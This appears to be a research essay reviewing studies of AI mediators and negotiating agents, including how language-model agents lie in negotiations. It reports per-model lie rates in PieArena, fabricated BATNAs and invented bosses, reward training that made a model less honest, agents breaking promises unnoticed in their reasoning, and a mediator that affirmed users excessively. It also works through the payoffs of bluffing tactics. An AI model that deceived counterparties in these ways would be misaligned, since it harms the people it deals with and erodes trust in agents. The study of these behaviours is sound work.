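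4. After the conversation, a summary module writes a one-page report for a human mediator.

The report ranks the party's preferences and separates the points the party won't give up from those where it is flexible. The other side would gain a great deal from reading it. But none of the published prompts has the interviewer ask what the party wants to keep private, so a mediator who receives the report can't tell which parts it may share with the other side. Labeling each item as private or shareable would solve this.

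Bergen and Kraus tested the program on 38 students, who prepared for an invented dispute with two roommates over chores, quiet hours and guests. Twenty talked to the program and 18 to a human mediator, for eight to ten minutes. Trust in the mediator and confidence in a good outcome for everyone rose by similar amounts in both groups. On a five-point scale, trust went from 2.80 to 3.47 with the program and from 3.09 to 3.73 with a human. Neither kind of interview made the students feel reliably better prepared to understand their roommates.

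The program also judged the students more accurately than the human mediators did. Its root-mean-square error (the square root of the average squared error) was 0.61 points, compared with 0.95 for the mediators. A judge who was one point off on 37% of the ratings and exactly right on the rest would have an error of 0.61. Being one point off on 90% of them would raise the error to 0.95.

But only three of the 11 ratings concern the issues in dispute. The others cover states of mind, such as trust in the mediator and confidence about negotiating, so the program could have a low average error and still misjudge how much someone cares about quiet hours. Even a correct rating of 5 for quiet hours doesn't explain why they matter to that person. A student who has exams in May and one who works night shifts might give the same rating but need different solutions. The test therefore covers feelings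 and private priorities, but it doesn't show that the program can identify the interests behind those priorities.

Another problem was that the program affirmed what the students said in 36.6% of its messages, about twice the human mediators' rate of 18.9%. Students' average rating of how much the issues mattered rose by 0.20 points after they talked to the program and fell by 0.36 after they talked to a human. Bergen and Kraus take the rise as a sign that people were becoming more fixed in their positions. It could also mean that students understood their own needs better. An equal rise on every issue wouldn't remove an opportunity to trade, because that depends on how much one issue matters relative to another.

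For a second study, with 22 students, they made the critic stricter and told the dialogue module to challenge vague answers and ask questions such as what would happen if a roommate saw things completely differently. The share of affirming messages fell to 16.8%. Confidence about negotiating rose reliably, which it hadn't with the first version, but the increase in trust was now small enough to be chance. They don't report whether the issue ratings stopped rising.

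No student in either study went on to negotiate. The program also interviews one party without knowing what the others want, so it can't find a trade by itself. It could interview every roommate at the same time and let a mediator who reads all the reports look for a trade, but Bergen and Kraus haven't yet tested this. They warn that a summary might misrepresent a party's interests, and a mediator who relied on it would repeat the error in the draft.

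### A quarrel over a basketball jersey

In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, Hale and Gratch (2026) tested the later steps, using mediators that already had both sides' priorities. They recruited 164 people in the United States through Prolific to play an online seller. The buyer, played by GPT-4o, had ordered a basketball jersey for a sick nephew and believed the wrong one had arrived. The seller blamed the buyer for misreading the listing, and each had posted a bad review of the other. The buyer and seller had to settle the refund, the two reviews and any apologies.

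Each seller divided 100 points among these issues and could earn up to $3 extra for getting what they had said they wanted. The buyer always put 57 points on the refund and 14 on keeping its review online. Sellers put an average of 38.9 points on refusing the refund and 30.3 on having the buyer's review removed. If the two sides settle on a partial refund and the buyer's review stays up, the buyer gets 42.5 points from these two issues and a seller with the average weights gets 19.5. If they instead trade a full refund for removal of the review, the buyer gets 57 and the seller 30.3, so both gain.

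The researchers randomly assigned each dispute an AI mediator, a human mediator or no mediator. The human mediators were 50 other Prolific workers without professional training. The AI mediator used two OpenAI models. After every message from the buyer or seller, GPT-5 mini rated the need to step in from 1 to 10, and if the score was above 7, GPT-5 wrote a message. Both kinds of mediator received nearly the same instructions, which told them to let the parties settle on their own if possible and to step in when tempers rose or talks stalled.

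| | AI mediator | Human mediator | No mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disputes | 55 | 50 | 59 |
| Disputes that ended in a walk-away | 47.3% | 58.0% | 54.2% |
| Mediator messages per dispute | 7.1 | 6.2 | – |
| Chances to speak that the mediator used to suggest a trade-off | 38% | 7% | – |
| Coded functions per mediator message | 3.12 | 1.07 | – |

The difference in walk-aways could easily be due to chance. The study would have needed about 340 disputes with AI mediators and 340 with human mediators to have an 80% chance of detecting a real gap of this size.

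The evidence on emotion is stronger. A language model rated the feelings in the sellers' messages, and the average share of anger, fear and sadness fell from 0.24 just before the AI mediator spoke to 0.18 just after. Human mediators produced no reliable change. The model's ratings agreed moderately well with people's ratings for anger, but hardly at all for fear and sadness.

Anger can end talks that are close to a deal. In one dispute, a human mediator suggested a refund if the buyer returned the jersey. The seller agreed at once, and the buyer was willing to send it back, but they argued over reviews and an apology, and the talks collapsed.

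### Where there was more to trade

Hale and Gratch expected a good mediator to matter most when the two sides had different priorities. They measured the room for joint gains by comparing the buyer's list of weights, *x*, with the seller's, *y*:

integrative potential = 1 − (x · y) / (|x| |y|)

The dot means multiplying the two sides' weights on each issue and adding the results, and the bars mean the length of each list of weights, treated as a vector. The result is 0 if both sides weight the issues identically and 1 if they care about entirely different issues. Pairing this buyer with a seller who has the average weights gives an integrative potential of only 0.08. With a seller who puts 70 points on the buyer's review and 10 on each other issue, it is 0.59.

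As integrative potential rose, the parties earned more joint points with an AI mediator relative to a human one. The p-value was 0.056, meaning that a pattern at least this strong would appear by chance in about 1 in 18 such experiments if integrative potential had no effect on the gap. The p-value was 0.04 for the seller's points alone and 0.16 for the buyer's.

Better trades are only one possible explanation, because the researchers counted a walk-away as zero points. An AI mediator that prevented more walk-aways in high-potential disputes would produce the same pattern even if its deals were no better. The comparison also left out disputes without a mediator, so it can't show that an AI mediator creates more value than no mediator. Part of the gap could come from untrained human mediators hindering the negotiations.

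The AI mediators suggested trade-offs over five times as often as the human mediators, although they sent only 15% more messages. One offered the parties a choice between two packages. In the first, the buyer would apologise, and the seller would take down its review and give a 20% store credit. In the second, the buyer would return the jersey at its own expense for a full refund, and both would post neutral updates. A human mediator, in a message in the same category, said only that both sides would have to compromise.

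The AI mediator proposed store credit, return postage and neutral updates, none of which was among the scored issues. Proposing unlisted options is rare in this research, but the points couldn't show whether these options helped. The experiment also didn't test whether a mediator can learn private priorities, since both kinds of mediator could see the weights. The published instructions told them when to speak, but not which weights to keep confidential.

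### What the count of functions measures

The figures of 3.12 and 1.07 come from a scheme that codes negotiation messages by function, such as suggesting a trade-off, changing an offer, asking for clarification, managing time or active listening. A language model labelled the mediators' messages and could give one message several codes. For example, one AI message summarised what each side wanted and then asked whether they would consider either of two packages, which would plausibly count as active listening, a trade-off and a changed offer.

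The count supports only the claim that a typical AI message did about three recognisable things and a typical human message did one. It does not measure how well the message did them. Asking for clarification counts as one function whether the question uncovers a misunderstanding or irritates the parties. Longer messages have room for more functions, and someone typing in a live dispute may prefer to make a single point. Hale and Gratch checked the model's emotion ratings against people's but report no such check for these codes, so the model may also have recognised functions more readily in polished text written by a related model.

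The share of opportunities in which the mediators suggested a trade-off is more informative, because it measures a specific behaviour that could plausibly create value. But the researchers didn't vary how often the mediators suggested trade-offs, so they can't say whether the suggestions caused the gains. An AI mediator forbidden to suggest trade-offs would be a useful comparison.

### Agreement as the wrong target

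A mediator can get more agreements by pressing people into bad ones. In the jersey experiment, human mediators earned an extra $1.50 to $3.00 only if the parties agreed, so they had a reason to prefer any deal to none. The parties got zero points for walking away, which made every possible deal at least as good as no deal, so the experiment couldn't have shown mediators pressing people into deals that were worse than walking away.

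This harm could easily occur in the job offer. Suppose each side's BATNA is worth 72 points and nobody has thought of early office days. A mediator that is paid for agreements would recommend the logrolled deal, which gives each side only 70 points, and might tell each side that the other can't concede any more. A good mediator would tell them to keep looking for a better deal or walk away.

Simulated disputes suggest that parties can reach agreement more often without being more satisfied. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research*, simulated mediations based on 330 real Chinese civil disputes, with language models playing every role. When the researchers told all the parties to put the others' interests first, agreement rose from 82% to 97%, but average satisfaction fell from 54.8 to 53.4 out of 100. When they told the parties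 to seek solutions that met everyone's concerns, agreement reached 99% and average satisfaction 61.1. A mediator judged only by its agreement rate would look almost equally good in both cases. However, simulated satisfaction is a weak proxy for real satisfaction, and the legal experts who rated it disagreed a good deal with each other.

Liu and colleagues scored simulated mediators by how far the parties' views converged. Among competitive parties, consensus rose by 10.7 percentage points with a mediator designed to notice emotional and reasoning problems, compared with 6.8 points without a mediator. Among parties who avoided difficult topics, it rose by 13.3 points with that mediator and 17.5 without one. The smaller rise may mean that the mediator was unhelpful, or that it made people discuss what they had been avoiding. Consensus often dropped right after a good intervention, and Liu and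 colleagues suggest that bringing out a hidden disagreement can lower it for a while. Their score doesn't include the value of the final deal, so it can't be used to distinguish useful arguments from pointless ones.

### An adviser on each side

The largest claim for advisers comes from Yadvinder Singh Rana, a professor of cross-cultural negotiation. The data deposit for his study, *When AI Joins the Table*, describes an experiment with 120 senior executives. They represented either a law firm that was splitting in two or another firm negotiating to buy its specialised law books. Only some executives had ChatGPT, and each of the four conditions ran 15 times. The ChatGPT training took two and a half hours. The executives then prepared for an hour and negotiated for 35 minutes, with one three-minute break in which they could consult ChatGPT again.

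When both sides had ChatGPT, joint gains were 84.4% higher than when neither did. The deposit confirms that figure, but it also reports that information sharing rose by 28.7%, which contradicts the accompanying claim that the executives shared less. *The Future of Negotiation*, a page from Rana's podcast AI meets Negotiation Expertise, has "decreased information sharing" in its description and the 28.7% increase in its summary of the study. In an interview on the same podcast, *Why AI Gives Negotiators 48% Better Outcomes (Even Without Trust)*, Rana again says that the parties exchanged less. The two claims could be compatible if pairs with ChatGPT shared more on average, but the pairs that shared most gained least. As it stands, the experiment is poor evidence that advisers can replace an exchange of information.

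The 84.4% is also hard to interpret, because the deposit doesn't explain how it measured joint gains. Suppose a pair without ChatGPT makes a deal worth 100 points and would have had 80 with no deal, a joint gain of 20. If a pair with ChatGPT would also have had 80 but makes a deal worth 117, its joint gain is 37. That is 85% more, although the deal is worth only 17% more. The deposit also gives a figure of 45.3% for "value creation" without saying how that differs from joint gains. Nor does it make clear whether the executives without ChatGPT attended the training, which included an hour of practice on negotiation scenarios. If they didn't, the practice may account for some of the improvement.

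When only one side had ChatGPT, buyers who used it did 48.2% better than their counterparts, and sellers who used it did 40.6% better. An adviser can achieve that by helping its client take a larger share, so these figures don't show that the deals improved.

*Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), a larger experiment, found much smaller gains. In it, 243 people traded coloured chips in groups of three, each with private values for the colours. Depending on the game, players could use an AI adviser that recommended offers, a coach that commented on their own offers, or a delegate that acted for them. Groups in an earlier study without AI had reached 54% of the highest possible surplus. Access to the adviser added 0.6 percentage points and access to the coach added 2.6, both well within the range of chance. Access to the delegate added 8.4 points, but this was no longer statistically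 significant after the researchers corrected for making three comparisons. An 84.4% improvement on the 54% baseline would have brought the groups to 99% of the maximum.

Accepted trades that began with the adviser's help created an average of 3.20 points of joint surplus, compared with 2.68 for those that players proposed unaided. But 28% of players never used the adviser to make an offer, and others changed or ignored its recommendations. Players had 60 seconds for each turn, and the AI took more than ten seconds to respond. Even so, 44% of players said they would choose the adviser if they played again, while only 19% said they would choose the delegate.

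Rana's executives had an hour to question ChatGPT and think about the answers, so advice may help more before a negotiation than during it. They could also discuss ideas that nobody had listed, whereas chips serve no underlying purpose that could suggest new ones. The deposit reports a 58.5% increase in the development of creative solutions, but again doesn't explain how this was measured.

These differences also make it impossible to tell from current evidence whether advisers or mediators work better. Rana compared executives with and without ChatGPT in a business sale, while Hale and Gratch compared AI with untrained human mediators in a quarrel that more than half of the pairs abandoned. The mediators knew both sides' weights, but the advisers knew only one side's instructions. A fair comparison would give every pair the same negotiation, with a shared mediator for some pairs and an adviser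 for each side in the others.

Rana's explanation, which he says needs more research, is that each side uses ChatGPT to explore scenarios in advance and arrives with options the other might like. In the job offer example, the employer's adviser could list ten reasons someone might want to work from home and prepare an option for each. If one option is an office day that ends early, the candidate can accept it without mentioning the school run. A mediator that has interviewed the candidate needs to prepare only one option, but it must ask the candidate's permission before proposing it.

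## When agents misrepresent interests

A misrepresentation is a false or misleading statement about one's own interests, priorities or alternatives. The employer's agent would make one if it called early closing a painful sacrifice when the building is empty by four anyway. A candidate who accepts early office days without mentioning the school run is withholding information, but not misrepresenting anything. An agent can also misrepresent interests by mistake, which leaves the other side with the same false information as if the agent had lied.

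### Lies that move points and lies that destroy them

An agent can pretend to want an item it doesn't value so that it can later trade that item for something it does. In the Deal or No Deal scenario with three books, a hat and two balls, the hat was worth nothing to the agent and 6 points to its partner. The agent could claim to want the hat badly, then give it up in return for both balls. But the partner might believe the claim, let the agent keep the hat, and take both balls for itself.

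Overstating a BATNA can win concessions, but it can also prevent a deal. Suppose the employer in the job offer has no other applicant but claims to have one worth 80 points. A candidate with no alternative may believe this and accept less remote work, but one with an alternative worth 50 points will leave, because no mix of salary and remote work gives the employer 80 points and the candidate 50.

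A party can also hide a shared preference and demand a concession for it. Suppose the job offer also includes a start date, and both sides prefer June to September, with June worth 20 extra points to each. The employer pretends to prefer September, then agrees to June in return for the candidate giving up one remote day a week. If the candidate refuses, they may settle on a date halfway between the two, which neither wants.

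An agent can also misstate its principal's interests because it has misunderstood them. If a candidate's agent swaps the weights on salary and remote work, it gives up the one the candidate values more to gain the other, and an honest employer also gets a worse deal.

The table gives the points of the party that makes the misstatement, followed by the other side's.

| Misstatement | Honest deal | If it works | If it backfires |
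|---|---|---|---|
| Agent claims to want the hat | 8, 8 | 10, 6 | 6, 4 |
| Employer claims a BATNA of 80 | 70, 70 | 80, 46.7 | 0, 50 (no deal) |
| Employer hides its wish for a June start | 90, 90 | 96, 76 | 80, 80 |
| Candidate's agent swaps the weights by mistake | 70, 70 | – | 30, 30 |

Each of these lies, when it works, leaves the contract Pareto-efficient and changes only how the gains are divided, as a precise lie about priorities does. A lie that backfires leaves both sides worse off than the honest deal would have. An agent's mistake about its own principal's interests usually benefits nobody, and such mistakes may be common, judging by Anthropic's book exchange.

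### Feigned interest before language models

Human negotiators sometimes pretend to oppose an outcome they want, such as a particular start date, so that they can trade their agreement for a concession on another issue. *A nasty but effective negotiation strategy* (O'Connor and Carnevale, 1997) examined this tactic in a laboratory simulation where negotiators shared a preference on one issue but did not necessarily know it. In 28% of their negotiations, participants feigned opposition on that issue to gain an advantage on another.

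Some negotiators used the tactic by stating a false preference. Others kept quiet about their real one when the other side made an offer that suited them. For example, an employer that also wanted a June start might treat the candidate's request for June as a favour. O'Connor and Carnevale found that the tactic led to favourable outcomes, and that the best predictor of these was how much a negotiator aspired to get, rather than how accurately they read the other side. One possible reason is that a negotiator who keeps quiet doesn't have to guess, because the other side's offer reveals the shared preference.

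In 2017, neural networks that Mike Lewis and colleagues trained on Deal or No Deal behaved similarly. They sometimes asked for an item that was worth nothing to them and later gave it up as a compromise. Nobody had programmed them to do this. They had first learned to imitate conversations between people and then practised scoring points, so the tactic may have come from the conversations, the practice or both. The researchers described examples but didn't report how often this happened.

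### Counting lies in PieArena

To count false statements in PieArena, Zhu and colleagues had GPT-5 read each transcript alongside both sides' secret instructions and list every lie. The table shows lies per 100 messages when different models negotiated with each other without the added tracker and planner. One message can contain several lies, so a rate of 39.9 doesn't mean 39.9% of messages were dishonest.

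| Model | All negotiations | Price only | Several issues | Reputation score (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 39.9 | 24.0 | 47.9 | 63.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.9 | 35.4 | 33.2 | 64.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31.7 | 50.4 | 23.3 | 61.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 26.8 | 36.2 | 23.4 | 63.2 |
| GPT-5 | 22.6 | 28.9 | 19.6 | 64.1 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 18.2 | 22.7 | 16.1 | 60.5 |
| Grok 3 | 16.1 | 35.4 | 7.9 | 59.1 |
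| Grok 4 | 11.3 | 20.6 | 6.7 | 61.2 |

Most models lied more when price was the only issue. Zhu and colleagues suggest that this is because claims about costs and rival quotes are hard to check. Gemini 3 Pro, however, lied twice as often when there were several issues. The tracker and planner lowered Opus 4.5's lying rate to 19.1 but raised GPT-4.1's from 32.9 to 45.7.

The judge counted a statement as a lie if the agent presented it as fact and its instructions either contradicted it or gave no basis for it. Examples include a false budget or BATNA, an invented boss who had refused the terms, and a claim that signing bonuses had no cap when they did. Opinions, preferences and vague phrases such as "budget is tight" didn't count. The rates therefore include overstated BATNAs but exclude cases where an agent withheld information by staying silent. They also exclude most cases where an agent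 feigned interest or hid a preference it shared with the other side, because agents usually do this by stating preferences.

PieArena counted invented reasons as lies when an agent used them as leverage. Agents that negotiate over interests may be asked for reasons they were never given. Suppose a recruiter asks why the candidate wants a particular city, but the agent's instructions only assign points to that city. The agent must either decline to answer or make something up, such as a sick parent nearby. Some of the lies in PieArena may come from missing information like this. An agent that had interviewed a real principal would have less need to invent reasons.

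To check the judge, two people independently scored 96 transcripts. Their counts of lies correlated at 0.64 with each other, and GPT-5's counts correlated at 0.755 with their average, the highest of eight models tried as judges. But a judge that found twice as many lies as people did could have the same correlation, so the evidence supports the order of the models better than the exact rates. Zhu and colleagues also reranked the models without any judge made by the same company as the model it was judging, and no model moved more than two places.

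Agents that lied more than their counterparts got slightly better results. In 3,270 multi-issue deals, an agent that told one more lie per message than its counterpart took 3.2 percentage points more of the joint value on average. The lies may not have caused this, since a pushy agent might both lie more and concede less.

Zhu and colleagues measured reputation separately, by asking GPT-5.2 to rate how suitable each agent seemed for repeat business. Agents with lower scores than their counterparts took larger shares. But the models that lied most didn't have the worst reputations. GPT-5.2 had the best score of the 13 models, while Grok 3 Mini, which lied least, had the worst. The reputation judge never saw the agents' private instructions, so it could lower an agent's score for bad manners but couldn't recognise a plausible false budget. Real counterparts can't recognise one either until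 the lie comes out.

### Newer models and training for profit

*Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) tested newer models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. Two copies of a model bargained over the price of cheap goods such as rice and soap. In some negotiations, one side knew both price limits while the other knew only a range for its counterpart's limit. GPT-5.2, one of the five models tested, rated the informed side's honesty from 0 to 4. An outright lie scored 0, a misleading but technically true claim scored 1, and withholding information without lying scored 2.

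Each model's informed agents had average scores between 1.01 and 1.26, so they typically misled the other side when they could have kept quiet. In another condition, where each side knew only its own limit, an Opus 4.7 seller claimed a minimum price about a dollar above its real one. These scores can't show whether newer models lie more than the ones in PieArena, because the scales and negotiations differ.

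The informed agents' dishonesty didn't win them good deals. They took only 28% to 42% of the surplus, even though the other side tended to believe them. Miceli-Barone and colleagues think the informed agents drifted toward the ambitious figures their less informed counterparts named. The informed sellers in the car sale had also failed to profit from what they knew. But there were no honest informed agents to compare the dishonest ones with, so the lies may still have helped a little.

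Training agents for profit made lying more worthwhile and more common. Miceli-Barone and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-8B, a small Alibaba model, rewarding it for its own share of the surplus. Trained buyers that knew both sides' price limits moved the price in their favour by 45% of the surplus, and their honesty rating fell by 0.35 points. Training the model as a seller lowered its honesty rating by up to 0.72 points. In one version, the average price rose above the most the untrained buyer should have paid. When the researchers trained one model to play both sides, fewer negotiations ended in a deal, and the total gain fell by up to 14% of the available surplus.

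Neither experiment measured how often current models use the tactic that O'Connor and Carnevale studied. PieArena's judge mostly exempted such claims. The other experiment was a sale in which only the price was negotiated, so there was no second issue on which an agent could gain something in return for a false concession.

### How much bluffing to allow

Rule 4.1 of the American Bar Association's Model Rules of Professional Conduct forbids a lawyer from knowingly making a false statement of material fact to a third person. According to the official comment on the rule, estimates of price or value and statements about what settlement a party would accept ordinarily don't count as statements of material fact. A lawyer can therefore say that a client won't take less than $100,000 when the client would take $80,000, but inventing a rival bid would normally break the rule. By this standard, some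 of the false limits that PieArena's judge counted as lies would be acceptable.

James J. White, the law professor who later criticised *Getting to Yes*, defended this kind of bluffing in 1980. He considered misleading an opponent about one's true settling point to be the essence of negotiation. Experienced opponents expect such bluffs and discount them. An agent that follows a stricter rule could also put its principal at a disadvantage, especially if the other side's agent is free to bluff.

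The convention that negotiators may bluff about their limits is harder to defend when one side doesn't know it. A person buying a sofa from an agent may take "I can't go below $300" literally. If one model represents millions of people and routinely bluffs, its counterparts will learn to ignore all its statements about its priorities, including the true ones they need to find a trade. An agent can also protect its limit by declining to state it, without the embarrassment a person might feel.

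Permission to deceive may not help the agent that receives it. *Evolving Deception* (2026) compared bidding agents explicitly permitted to deceive with agents whose instructions didn't mention deception. In single-round bidding, GPT-5's density of deception rose from 0.64 to 0.78 with permission, but models' win rates didn't improve. In contests with several rounds, one group of strong models won 66% of the time with permission and 80% without it. Bidding has no shared preferences to hide, so the result may not apply to every negotiation.

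Anthropic's constitution for Claude (2026) sets a stricter standard than the lawyers' convention. Under it, Claude should be honest and considerate toward the other party in a negotiation without representing that party's interests. Even so, Claude Opus 4.7 had the lowest overall honesty score of the five models that Miceli-Barone and colleagues tested. But the constitution doesn't treat role-play as lying, and a model told to act as a market vendor may be role-playing, so the experiment is a weak test of how Claude would treat a real customer.

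In October 2026, the *Financial Times*, citing unnamed sources, reported that Anthropic was consulting law firms about how agents should negotiate. Loupia (2026), in *Les agents IA négocient à votre place*, describes the aim as learning how lawyers defend a client without crushing the other side. According to NDTV Profit's *Can AI Get You A Better Deal?*, Anthropic is working on what it calls "negotiating norms" and considering how an agent should judge whether other agents are reliable without becoming ever more suspicious. Anthropic declined to comment on the *Financial Times* report, according to Realtid.

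Anthropic's publications deal more with an agent's duties to its client than with what the agent may tell the other side. In its account of the office market, Anthropic warned in April that legal and policy frameworks for such agents "simply don't exist yet". According to Realtid, the researchers behind the book exchange point out that an American stockbroker must seek the best available price for a client. That rule requires loyalty to the client, but it doesn't settle whether the broker may bluff to get the price.

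### What each remedy catches

Claims about alternatives are the easiest to check, because real alternatives often leave documents. An employer that says it has another applicant can show a signed letter of interest to a trusted third party, who confirms that the applicant exists without passing on the details. Refusing even this gives the other side a reason to doubt the claim. Preferences are harder to check, since no document can prove that an employer would rather have someone start in September. A party can also mislead with a true statement, as when a candidate shows a real offer letter for a job they have already decided to turn down. *Artful Paltering*, by Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, distinguishes this tactic from making false statements and from failing to disclose information.

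Contingent contracts expose lies about facts that will emerge later. Suppose a car's owner says the transmission is sound, and the buyer offers $500 extra for a warranty that would cover a $3,000 repair. If the owner knows the chance of failure is 5%, they expect to pay $150 and accept. If they know it is 60%, they expect to pay $1,800 and refuse, which reveals the lie.

This method doesn't work for a feigned interest, because no later event shows whether the employer ever wanted September. It can't test an overstated BATNA either, since the employer never has to use its alternative once it has hired the candidate. But a flexible contract can limit the damage from an agent's own mistake. If the candidate can exchange salary for remote days at a fixed rate after three months, it does less harm if the agent swapped the weights on the two at the start.

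A party that expects to deal with the other side again risks its reputation by lying. In the job offer, a party can raise its score from 70 to 78.6 points with a precisely chosen misreport of its priorities. Suppose a supplier gains the same 8.6 points this way, but a customer who discovers the lie will insist on splitting every issue evenly in their next ten deals. The supplier would then lose 20 points on each of those deals, so lying lowers its expected total score if the chance of discovery is above 4.3%. In a single sale, there are no later deals to lose points on, so the same calculation gives the supplier no reason to be honest.

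Many lies about preferences are never discovered, which weakens the threat of a damaged reputation. A pattern can still expose a lie, such as when a supplier feigns reluctance to give up the same clause in forty contracts. But this deters lying only if the record follows the principal or the company that makes the agent, since otherwise a new agent starts with a clean record.

Evidence from agents with memory is mixed. *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026) compared agents' stated plans for their next turn in a sustainability game with what they did. The plans they declared were false 44% of the time when they had no permission to lie and 65% when they did. Letting agents remember their neighbours' behaviour reduced direct betrayals, which were already rare, but left the overall rate of false declarations about the same. In the voting games of Sarker and colleagues, agents quickly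 identified the saboteur but needed advice on how to use that knowledge.

Disclosing interests in stages limits how much a party can lose to any one lie. The candidate's agent might first say that remote work matters more to the candidate than salary, and reveal nothing else until the employer says which of the two it cares about more. If both rankings are honest, they are enough to find the deal that gives each side 70 points.

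The ranking is also too vague to help the employer tailor a lie. Suppose the employer thinks the candidate's weight on remote work is equally likely to be anywhere from 50 to 100, and a confidential program then collects exact weights from both sides and applies Nash's rule. No false report of its own weights would raise the employer's average score, whereas an employer that knew the candidate's exact weights could gain more than 8 points by lying. Staged disclosure can also expose a party whose offers contradict its stated priorities, such as an employer that claims to care most about attendance but keeps conceding remote days first, though it misses a liar whose offers are consistent with the lie.

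A platform where agents meet can ban false statements and check for them. Because it holds both sides' instructions, it can compare each message with those instructions before delivery, much as PieArena's judge did afterwards. This could catch false BATNAs and invented bosses. If the rule also covers preferences, it could catch feigned interest and false claims to oppose a June start. It would miss paltering, silence about a shared preference, lies a principal told its own agent, and honest mistakes in the instructions.

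False alarms are a problem too. Suppose 20 of every 100 messages contain a lie, and the checker catches 80% of these but also flags 5% of honest messages. It flags 16 dishonest messages and 4 honest ones, so one accusation in five is wrong. The platform would do better to ask the agent to correct or withdraw a flagged claim than to punish its principal automatically.

Checks on an agent's honesty have to come from outside the agent. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) found that most of the models it tested broke public promises without any sign in their written reasoning that they had noticed. An instruction to be honest can't stop an agent from breaking a promise if the agent doesn't connect its action with the promise. Miceli-Barone and colleagues saw a related problem after training a single Qwen3-8B model to play both sides. The messages stayed polite and bland while the offers moved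 past the other side's limit, so a rule about wording would have caught little.

### Staying honest without being exploited

The best protection against such offers is a limit the agent can't override. A separate program can store the value of the principal's BATNA and reject any contract worth less, whatever the other side has said. Like a mediator, the agent should refuse to answer any question about what its principal would accept, even when the true answer would help. It can disregard unproven claims about rival offers and respond to the proposed contract.

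An honest agent can test a suspicious preference by putting a price on it. Suppose the employer says that it wants to start in September, and the candidate's agent offers a choice of two packages with fully remote work:

| Package | Employer that really prefers September | Employer that secretly prefers June |
|---|---|---|
| September, salary 20% of the way toward the candidate's demand | 76 | 56 |
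| June, employer's salary | 70 | 90 |

An employer that really prefers September will give something up to get it. An employer that was pretending does better by taking June, and the candidate gives up nothing for that date. The employer could reject both packages and keep demanding a concession, but then it has to explain why it won't give anything up for something it claims to want. The same test works on the agent that pretended to want the hat. Its partner can offer the hat in return for both balls, which would leave the agent with 6 points.

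To keep either side from staying silent about a shared preference, both can write down their preferred start dates and reveal them at the same time. Neither can then wait for the other to ask for June and treat it as a favour. An employer who prefers June could still write September, but would risk the candidate writing September too. They would then have agreed on September, and the employer would lose 20 points.
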